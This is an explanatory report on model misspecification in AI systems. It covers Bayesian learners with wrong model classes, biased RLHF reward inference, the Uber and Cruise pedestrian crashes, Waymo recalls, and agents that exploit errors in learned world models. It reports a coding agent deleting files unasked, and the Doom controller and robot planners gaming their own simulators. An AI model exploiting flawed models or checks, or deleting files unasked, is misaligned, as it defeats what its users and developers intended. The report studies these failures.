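# Model misspecification in AI systems: when a wrong model of the world or of human preferences leads to misbehaviour

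## What it means for a model to be misspecified

In statistics and machine learning, a model is a description that predicts what will happen or how a person will behave. A weather forecast relies on a model of the atmosphere, and a self-driving car uses one to estimate where a cyclist will be in two seconds. Engineers write some models by hand, and learning systems build others by using data to choose among candidate descriptions. The set of candidates a system can consider is its model class. A model class is misspecified when it does not contain the true description, and in that case more data will not help the system find it.

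Misspecification matters for AI safety because an AI system uses its model to choose its actions. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, illustrates this with drones. A drone that delivers bombs is dangerous because of its goal, but a drone with the harmless goal of delivering pizza is also dangerous if its map marks a highway as the delivery address, since it will set the pizza down in traffic.

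In the strict definition, which comes from statistics and economics, a learner's family of models is correctly specified if it includes the true process and misspecified otherwise (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019, *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*). One of the paper's examples is a firm that estimates demand for its product but leaves out its competitors' prices. Even with decades of sales figures, the firm will still attribute the effects of its competitors' behaviour to other factors.

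Misspecification differs from overfitting, in which a learner with too little data mistakes noise for a pattern. Overfitting fades as data accumulate, but the error from misspecification does not. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives the standard example of fitting a straight line to points that lie on a curve. Even with plenty of points and a tolerable fit, the line's slope depends on which stretch of the curve the points came from, so a line fitted to one stretch can be badly wrong about the next.

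### What a learner does when the truth is missing

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability for each of its candidate models. After each observation, it multiplies each model's probability by the probability that model gave the observation, then rescales the results so they sum to one. These updated probabilities are the posterior. When the true model is among the candidates, the posterior normally concentrates on it.

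Suppose a coin lands heads 45% of the time, but a learner can consider only two possibilities, 20% heads or 60% heads, and starts with even odds between them. Each head triples the odds in favour of 60%, because heads is three times as likely if the 60% figure is right. Each tail halves the odds, because tails has a probability of 0.4 under the 60% figure and 0.8 under the 20% figure. A typical run of 100 flips has 45 heads and 55 tails, so the odds become 3⁴⁵/2⁵⁵, or about 80,000 to 1 in favour of 60%.

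Now someone offers the learner a bet of one unit on heads at even odds. It expects to win 60% of the time, for an average gain of 0.2 units a flip, but it actually wins 45% of the time and loses an average of 0.1 units a flip. Over another hundred flips, it expects to gain 20 units but loses 10 on average.

The learner's forecast was more accurate before it saw any data. With even odds between 20% and 60%, it forecast a 40% chance of heads, close to the true 45%, and would have turned the bet down. The data left it confident in a worse forecast, because a posterior only ranks the candidates against one another and doesn't measure how well the best one fits. A statistician would notice that 45 heads in 100 flips is far outside the 60, give or take 5, expected from a 60% coin, but Bayes' rule doesn't include this check.

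What decides the winner is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts data produced by another. For each possible outcome, take the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's probability, then average these logarithms using the true probabilities as weights:

D(P ‖ M) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / M(x) )

Here P is the truth, M is the model, and the sum runs over the outcomes x. The result is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For the coin:

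- the 60% candidate: 0.45 · ln(0.45/0.60) + 0.55 · ln(0.55/0.40) ≈ 0.046
- the 20% candidate: 0.45 · ln(0.45/0.20) + 0.55 · ln(0.55/0.80) ≈ 0.159

The gap is 0.113 per flip, or 11.3 over 100 flips, and e^11.3 is again about 80,000. The best-fitting model is the member of the model class with the smallest divergence from the truth, and the odds in its favour grow exponentially with the amount of data.

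The general result comes from the statistician Robert Berk, who was the first to study the question according to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017). Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of candidates, which later work describes as those closest to the truth in KL divergence. If the set has one member, the learner becomes certain of it. If it has several, the learner may never settle. For example, if a coin is fair but the learner can consider only 30% or 70% heads, the two candidates are equally wrong, and the odds between them keep shifting for ever, at times reaching near-certainty in one and later in the other. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006)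 extended the result to very rich model classes, on the condition, among others, that the prior gives enough weight to the neighbourhood of the best-fitting model.

Without these conditions, a learner can miss even the best-fitting model, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed with a simple example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. For each data point they tossed a fair coin. On heads they drew a random input and an output that was pure noise around zero; on tails they set both to exactly zero. The model class contained simple and complicated curves, all of which wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The best-fitting model, a flat line at zero, was in the class. Yet as the data grew, the posterior moved to more and more complicated curves, and its predictions were poor. Giving each observation less than its full weight fixed the problem.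 Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often real data behave like this. Berk's result therefore describes a relatively good case, in which a learner whose models are all wrong at least finds the best-fitting one.

The coin is also an easy case because the learner's bets don't affect how it lands. Many AI systems learn from data that their own actions produce, so a wrong model can lead a system to act in ways that keep it from collecting the data that would correct the model.

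### Wrong class, false belief, uncertainty, wrong goal

Losing money on heads does not prove that a bettor's model class is misspecified, because four bettors could each bet a unit on a coin that lands heads 45% of the time for four different reasons.

The misspecified bettor can consider only 20% and 60%. It will go on losing until someone changes the list.

The uncertain bettor starts by treating every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and has seen three flips, two of them heads. Its average estimate is 60%, the same as the misspecified bettor's, and it takes the same bet. But its probabilities are spread widely, so it can tell that its estimate is unreliable and could ask for more flips before betting a large amount. After a few hundred flips, its estimate will be close to 45% and it will stop taking the bet.

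The bettor with a false belief considers both 45%, the true value, and 60%, but starts out 1,000 to 1 in favour of 60%. Evidence corrects this belief if the bettor gets to see it. In a typical run, about 150 flips bring the odds back to even, and the bettor stops betting soon after.

The last bettor correctly models the coin as landing heads 45% of the time. It loses its owner's money because the owner gave it the wrong objective by paying it a commission for every bet placed.

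This last fault is goal misspecification, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in the second *International AI Safety Report* as a developer or user giving a system a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the one they intended. They also describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. In their example, an agent learned to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was always in the same spot during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

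Writers on AI often use "misspecification" on its own to mean a faulty goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), for instance, applies it to the gap between a training objective and what the developer really wants. By contrast, in *Epistemic Traps*, a theoretical study of AI agents by Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), a utility function represents the agent's goal, a separate model class contains its possible pictures of the world, and "misspecified" describes the model class. From here on, this report uses the word in that sense and calls a faulty objective "goal misspecification".

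Telling a false belief from a misspecified model is easy in the coin example and hard in a large neural network. The coin example has only two candidates, so anyone can see that 45% is missing. Nobody can list everything a language model is able to represent, so when it acts on a mistaken picture, it is often impossible to tell whether it could not represent the right one or could represent it but favoured another. The distinction still matters in practice, because evidence should correct a false belief, while a misspecified model will stay wrong until someone adds what is missing.

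### Where a model can be wrong

A system that works among people needs to get at least three things right. The first is how the world works, such as what is on the road, how a machine responds to its controls, or whether a computer network is real or simulated. The second is what the people around it know and can do. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a system that learns by watching people and sees someone repeatedly forget a password and reset it. If the system has no notion of forgetting, it might conclude that the person likes resetting passwords. The third is how people's behaviour reflects what they want.

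A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Designers can write one by hand for a board game but can hardly write one for "be helpful", so they often try to infer it from people's behaviour or feedback. This is called reward inference, and its best-known form, inverse reinforcement learning, uses people's observed actions. Steinhardt and Evans stress that nobody ever observes the reward function itself. Every method therefore needs a human model, which is an assumption that links what people want to what they do or say.

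The usual human model is Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often but make random slips. If a person compares options A and B, whose rewards are r(A) and r(B), the chance that they pick A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 1, a person choosing between two options picks the better one 73% of the time if it is better by one point, and 88% of the time if it is better by two. When β is 0, they choose at random. The formula is convenient, but it assumes a lot about people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate the value of every option exactly.

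Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies this formula on a large scale. Developers show people pairs of a system's answers and ask which is better. They use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the system to produce answers that score highly. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that developers typically fix β at one value for everyone, which treats human error as uniform noise. Real errors often lean in one direction. They illustrate this with a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Most people judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

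Suppose that 80% of raters prefer the wrong answer about Linda. Under the Boltzmann formula, a majority can prefer the worse answer only by chance in the sample, so reward inference assigns the wrong answer a higher reward, by about 1.4 points if β is 1. Adding more raters increases confidence in this mistaken ranking, as adding more flips did with the coin.

The error here is harder to detect than in the coin example. A 60% coin model predicts the flips badly, so a simple count would expose it. The mistaken reward function predicts the raters' choices exactly, 80 to 20, so the comparisons don't reveal the error. The list leaves out the true explanation, which is the correct reward function combined with people who err in a consistent direction. Steinhardt warns more generally that a model can predict everything anyone observes and still be wrong about a quantity nobody observes, which here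 is what people want. The inferred reward function then becomes the system's training objective, so the system is trained toward the wrong goal.

### The correction test

From the outside, a wrong model and a wrong goal can look the same. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents with AI systems, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files without being asked. The agent may be pursuing an objective at odds with the user's, or it may have misunderstood the instructions or lost track of them. These problems have different remedies. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, from mistakes, where the system does not know it is causing harm. An agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads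 a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most such mistakes. Their distinction does not quite match the one between wrong goals and wrong models, because they count it as misalignment when training has taught a system to believe sincerely that some harmful action is good.

A thought experiment, named the correction test here, sorts the cases more directly. It asks whether the misbehaviour would stop if the system's model were corrected and its goal left unchanged. With an accurate map, the pizza drone delivers to the door, but the bomb drone becomes more dangerous. If 45% is added to the misspecified bettor's list, then after a typical 100 flips the odds favour 45% over 60% by nearly 100 to 1 and the bettor stops, whereas the bettor on commission keeps betting. Where a system has inferred its goal from people, the test corrects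 its model of humans and leaves the instruction to do what people want unchanged.

The following sections apply this test to eight cases, from a fatal road accident to security incidents in 2026. In some cases researchers have run something close to it as an experiment, while in others we can only reason about what would have happened. A positive result shows that the misbehaviour depended on the wrong model, but not that the system's goal is good, since a bad goal may not have affected its behaviour in that situation. A negative result is also hard to interpret, especially with language models, because a system that is told the truth may not act on it.

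## The self-driving car that did not expect a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

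The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The car was travelling at 44 mph and could have stopped in about 135 feet, even within the software's limits on hard braking. Nothing blocked the view, and the system logged no sensor failure. The car kept going because its software did not predict that she would enter its lane until she was already in it.

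### How the software predicted where things would go

The software first labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or "other" if it was unknown. It normally also assigned a goal based on the label, which was where an object of that kind would usually be heading. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane got the goal of driving along that lane. The software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, a record of where it had been, to produce possible paths. If one of those paths crossed the car's own, the car slowed down or steered away.

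Under this scheme, pedestrians near a crosswalk had a goal, but pedestrians elsewhere did not, because the design did not account for jaywalking (crossing away from a crosswalk). The software could still use a jaywalker's observed speed and direction to predict a crossing, as long as it kept labelling the person a pedestrian.

The other weakness was that the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software then had to predict the object's path from its goal alone. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

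The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributed to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, and it kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
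| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software treated her as either stationary or moving along the road, depending on whether it had kept its latest label for her long enough to calculate a speed. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer to the right of what it took to be a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved further across and there was no longer room to steer around her.

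The software registered an emergency only at this point, and it still did not brake. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. It had built in a one-second delay, called action suppression, whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 0.71 g (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity). During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the human operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert the operator. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, braking within the limit could no longer prevent the collision. The design did not allow hard braking merely to make a collision less severe, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, and it hit her at 39 mph.

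The path predictor comes close to the strict definition of a misspecified model. Given the labels the software assigned to the woman and its repeated deletion of her tracking history, the predictor's possible paths for her did not include walking across the road. More driving would not have added that path. Uber's test fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company's training course had them practise for this on a closed track. The people at Uber knew about the hazard, but the software could not assign jaywalking as a pedestrian's goal.

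The designers had the software assume that any object labelled "other" would not move. The label ought to have helped, since it recorded that the object fitted none of the software's categories, but because of this assumption the software confidently predicted the position of an object it had not identified.

### What else went wrong

The NTSB named the operator, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking, enough to avoid the crash.

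The board traced the operator's distraction to an inadequate safety culture at Uber. The company filmed its operators but rarely checked the footage. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one. It had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The board also listed as contributing factors Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the conduct of the pedestrian, who was crossing in front of traffic with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

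Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of the woman's walk. In 17 the car missed her, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo system braked when it detected someone on a collision course, without needing to work out where the person meant to go.

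The board reasoned that developers should expect unfinished software to fail, so the danger depends on the safeguards around it. On that view, the software's failure to expect jaywalkers was an ordinary flaw, and Uber's fault was removing the safeguards that would have caught it. The evidence supports this, since either an alert operator or the factory brakes would probably have saved the woman's life. But the evidence is also compatible with the flawed model having been a cause in its own right.

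### Running the crash again with a corrected model

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere and kept an object's history when its label changed. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and left the Volvo system switched on. At the NTSB's prompting, Uber then simulated the recorded circumstances of the crash with a September 2018 version of the software. It labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, when she was about 290 feet away. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path, braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, and avoided her.

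This simulation is about as close to a correction test as a fatal accident allows. The car still had the goal of following its route without hitting anyone, but with a changed model it no longer hit the pedestrian. However, Uber ran the simulation itself and changed several things at once.

A car that started braking four seconds away from her could have stopped in time under the old braking rules, since this takes only about 0.25 g, roughly a third of what those rules permitted. If Uber had changed only the braking rules and left the predictions wrong, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds away would still have hit her at very roughly 25 mph, unless the slowdown had given her time to get clear.

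The rerun supports the claim that an accurate model would have prevented the crash, but it does not show that the missing jaywalking goal was the decisive fault. The new software recognised her as a pedestrian early and kept that classification, and under the old design a lasting pedestrian label might have been enough to predict from her speed that she would cross. The rerun also does not show what drawbacks the fix had. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

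### The car that mistook a frontal collision for a side one

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Both may favour Cruise, which paid for them. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not General Motors'. Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied, but its central finding is damaging to Cruise and matches what the company had already told regulators.

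A human driver in a Nissan, one lane to the left, struck the woman first as she crossed against the signal, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise software had been tracking both her and the Nissan correctly, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it planned the car's route without accounting for that collision or where it might throw her. The car sped up slightly, from 17.6 to 19.1 mph, and began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her.

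Exponent judged that the car might not have been able to avoid her, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. But its own figures suggest the car may have had time. A braking command issued at least 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the impact, and the Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the car did. Software that treated a crash in the next lane as a reason to brake would have had about two seconds to spare. Exponent listed the failure to anticipate her entering the lane as a contributing factor.

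The software then made a separate error. It was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but after a side collision it would move to the outermost lane before stopping. It estimated the point of impact from where it had last tracked the object. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software classified the impact as a side collision.

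The car braked to a halt with the woman underneath, paused for less than a tenth of a second, and started moving again to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the spot as a valid place to stop. The car reached 7.7 mph. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Her body's resistance made the wheels slip and then turn at different rates. The software misidentified this as a vehicle fault and stopped the car, 8.8 seconds after it first hit her. Exponent noted that an alert human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

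The Tempe crash began with how Uber's software labelled the woman, but labels made no difference here, because Cruise's software responded to every struck object that was not a vehicle as if it were a person. Uber's software also had no way to expect the woman to cross, whereas Cruise's software could recognise a frontal collision. The car's mistake about where the impact was is therefore a false belief and not a misspecified model. It is less clear whether the software could represent a person trapped underneath, since Cruise blacked out much of the published detail on its collision responses.

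Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that its system had "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision" (Fortune, 2023). It said in its recall filing that the same fault could arise after other collisions with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles (NHTSA, 2023) to update the software that detects collisions and chooses the response.

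Judging by the software's design, the dragging passes the correction test. If the software had located the impact at the front of the car, its existing rules would have called for an emergency stop. A correct map might also have kept the car in place. The update did not address all of the regulator's concerns, because the recall covered only what cars did after a collision. NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians, after two crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

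### Floods, closed ramps and power cuts

Waymo, now the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, says its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, based on its own data from 170 million driverless miles (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). Its cars can at least react to people who appear in unexpected places. When a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo car braked from 17 mph to under 6 before hitting the child, by the company's account (Motor1, *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, 2026). The child had minor injuries, and the crash led to an investigation.

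Waymo's recalls concern other road situations. In 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars after minor crashes with obstacles in the road. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, and the company recalled 3,791 vehicles.

The flood case differs from Tempe because the software had recognised the water. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) cites NHTSA's finding that the software could recognise the hazard and slow down, yet still let the car drive in. The software may have underestimated the danger, which would be an error in its model, or it may have estimated the danger correctly and followed a rule that tolerated too much risk, which a better model would not have fixed. The public recall notices do not include enough detail to tell which, so the correction test is inconclusive here.

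Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo's first fix, made on the day of the incident, was to tighten its weather restrictions and update its maps. These measures keep cars away from places likely to flood but do not change what a car does when it meets deep water. They also depend on someone correctly predicting where the water will be. In May, Waymo was still developing the full remedy.

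In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars that might enter freeway construction zones and could do so at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had driven past signs announcing that the ramp was closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Motor1 reports at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo took its cars off freeways while it worked on an update to detect and avoid construction zones. Such an update would correct the model directly, and its success could be judged by whether the cars stop entering closed roads once Waymo lets them back on the freeway.

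Self-driving cars have also had trouble on roads where people direct the traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes one recall for closed freeway lanes and another for intersections under manual traffic control. Days earlier, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department complained, among other things, that a car had tried to get past a highway patrol cruiser that was deliberately holding up traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

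Nobody can list every such situation in advance. Ordinary traffic was enough to expose the gaps in these cars' models, even though the cars weren't searching for them as the planners in the next section do. Stopping whenever the car met something it could not interpret would have saved a life in Tempe, but whether stopping is safe depends on what is around the car, and the car has to rely on its model for that as well. IBTimes UK reports that Waymo's cars halted in traffic and caused gridlock during the San Francisco power cuts of December 2025. Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some collisions because a car standing in a live lane is a hazard.

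## Agents trained inside a simulator they learned themselves

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict its environment and then plans or practises inside its own predictions. Because it searches those predictions for the best thing to do, it runs into gaps in its model far more often than a self-driving car does.

The agent first acts, often at random, and records what it observed, what it did and what happened next. A neural network called a world model learns from these records to predict the next observation from the current one and an action. The model can use each prediction as its next input, so it can generate long simulated sequences.

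An agent that plans uses its world model each time it has to act. It predicts the outcomes of many action sequences, scores them and carries out the best. An agent that trains in imagination practises inside the world model until it has a good policy (a rule for choosing actions), which it then uses in the real environment. Imagined practice uses few resources, and mistakes made during it do no damage. But the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that this training builds the world model's prediction errors into the policy, whereas in planning they affect the current choice.

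### Why searching harder can make things worse

Suppose an agent compares plans that are all worth 50 points, and its world model estimates the value of each with a random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, which probably has a large error in its favour.

| Plans compared | Average estimate for the chosen plan | Real value |
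|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 65 | 50 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 50 |

When an agent picks the plan with the highest estimated value, it tends to overestimate that plan's value, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. For N equally good plans and estimation errors of standard deviation σ, the overestimate is roughly σ√(2 ln N) (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Search or Scoring?*), though this formula is somewhat too high for small N.

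So far the agent has lost nothing, since every plan is worth the same. But if one plan is worth 60, and the training data cover it so well that the model estimates its value exactly, the agent picks it over three of the uncertain 50-point plans about 60% of the time. Against ten it picks the 60-point plan 18% of the time, and against a hundred about once in 30 million tries. Learned models have this weakness because they predict well near their training data and worse away from it, so a wider search gives the agent more unfamiliar plans to overrate.

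Researchers call the resulting behaviour model exploitation. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that passes through walls in a simulated maze. It also includes the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian as an example. That stretches the term, because no search had steered the car towards its error.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, a model that does not rank all policies as the real environment does will rank at least one worse policy above a better one. Its errors cannot be limited to treating unequal policies as equal. The result applies when the agent can vary its behaviour continuously, for instance by adjusting how often it takes each action. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not prevent this. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions,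 and it shows that a reversed pair exists, not that training will find it or that the reversal is large.

The same work also shows how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces after any single action, and let ε be the largest reversal the designer will tolerate, in units of the maximum reward for one step. Reversals larger than ε are impossible as long as the agent's effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which it counts rewards, is at most

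H = ½ · [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

If ε is 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model that misplaces 1% of the probability is then safe for 11 steps, and one that misplaces 0.01% is safe for 101, so planning about ten times as far requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

### The agent that won only in its imagination

The best-known demonstration, in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), uses a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

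Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a very small controller entirely inside these predictions, using an evolutionary method that favours variants that survive longer.

In early runs, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters in the learned simulator from firing. When a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that made the fireball vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could also read the predicting network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

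Their remedy was to make the learned game more random. A setting called temperature controls how widely the world model samples from its predictions. They trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested each in the real game (the ± figures show the spread between games):

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
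| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect imagined scores had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, they scored well without cheating because the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Raising the temperature makes the network's response less predictable, so tricks that depend on its exact response stop working, while dodging still works. Too much randomness makes the learned game too hard to learn from. The best temperature, 1.15, could be identified only by testing controllers in the real game, not from their scores in the learned one.

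The controller's goal was the same throughout, so the result partly passes the correction test, but adding randomness does not make a model accurate. The compressed frames did not preserve the number of monsters, and the predicting network could not recover what they left out. Training on better data might have corrected the error about the fireballs, which makes that error closer to a false belief. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, says that in such training "the agent optimizes against the quirks of a neural network."

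### The same effect in the simulators of 2026

Jia and colleagues tested whether planners for simulated robots exploit errors in their learned world models. The models predict a compressed version of the camera image, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted image comes closest to a picture of the goal. On 112 short manipulation tasks from the Metaworld benchmark, the planner using one world model fully solved 45. Making the search four times larger improved the predicted result on 108 of the tasks, but the planner then solved only 43. With a second world model, the larger search raised successes from 27 to 34, though this difference could be due to chance.

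To find the cause, Jia and colleagues gave the first model action sequences that they knew would reach the goal. The model predicted that these would end at a distance of 0.58 from the goal, when the true distance was zero, and that the planner's own choices would end closer, at 0.32. The distance measure itself worked well on images of what really happened, separating successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On the predicted images it scored 0.54.

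A larger search did help on another task, PushT, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. On this task the model usually scored the known solution higher than the planner's choice, but the search had not found it. Jia and colleagues then degraded the model by storing its parameters less precisely, leaving the task and the planner unchanged. Failures in which the model overrated a bad plan rose from 22% of the planner's failures at full precision to 90% at five bits per parameter. Making only the model worse, the reverse of the correction test, was enough to produce the exploitation.

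*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of planner, which improves a plan by many small adjustments, as it steered a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. The first ten adjustments cut the real error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90, the real error was 23.4, but the predicted error had kept falling, and the gap between the two had grown from 8.6 to 16.7. When the model had to choose the best of eight plans taken from recorded behaviour, it succeeded 27% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. When it had to choose among plans that the planner had optimised using the model's own predictions, it did no better than chance.

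Some planners show little sign of exploiting errors in their learned model. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated its returns by about the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19 points when looking ten steps ahead, and the stronger optimiser was no worse than random sampling. This suggests the overestimate came from how the system learned to value outcomes, not from the search. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on one balancing task, and attributes their small size to a short horizon and replanning at every step.

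A robot policy trained in a learned simulator is rewarded for failed attempts that the simulator shows as successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared the success rates that learned video simulators predicted for robot policies with the policies' true rates. The baseline simulators often showed a task as complete after the robot had missed its grasp, and their predicted success rates were off by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Further training reduced this error to 7.1 points.

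Developers now train software agents this way too, using a language model to simulate the computer. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained the same agent in two such simulators and tested it on two outside benchmarks of everyday digital work, where it had scored 65.4 and 47.9 before the training. After training inside a general-purpose language model, it scored 66.7 and 47.8. After training inside a model built for simulation, it scored 69.7 and 55.0. Neither simulator was close to exact, with fidelity scores of 50.8 and 58.7 out of 100, respectively. The agent's gains cannot have come just from exploiting a simulator's quirks, because they showed up on outside benchmarks.

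The simulator's accuracy mattered more for some tasks than for others. For web search, the team had the simulator invent a fictional world, so that the agent could not answer from memory or mistake made-up results for facts. The agent had to learn how to search, which it could do even if all the facts were false. It reached 50.3% on real search tasks, against 45.6% for an agent trained with a live search engine.

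Errors about the state of the machine are more harmful. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *EnvSimBench* that simulators based on language models lose track of state without warning, which corrupts the agent's rewards. For example, an agent might delete a file, see it reappear some steps later and lose credit for the deletion. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), simulated environments are least reliable when they imitate human users, because language models in that role make agents look more capable than they are.

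### What the remedies cost and what they miss

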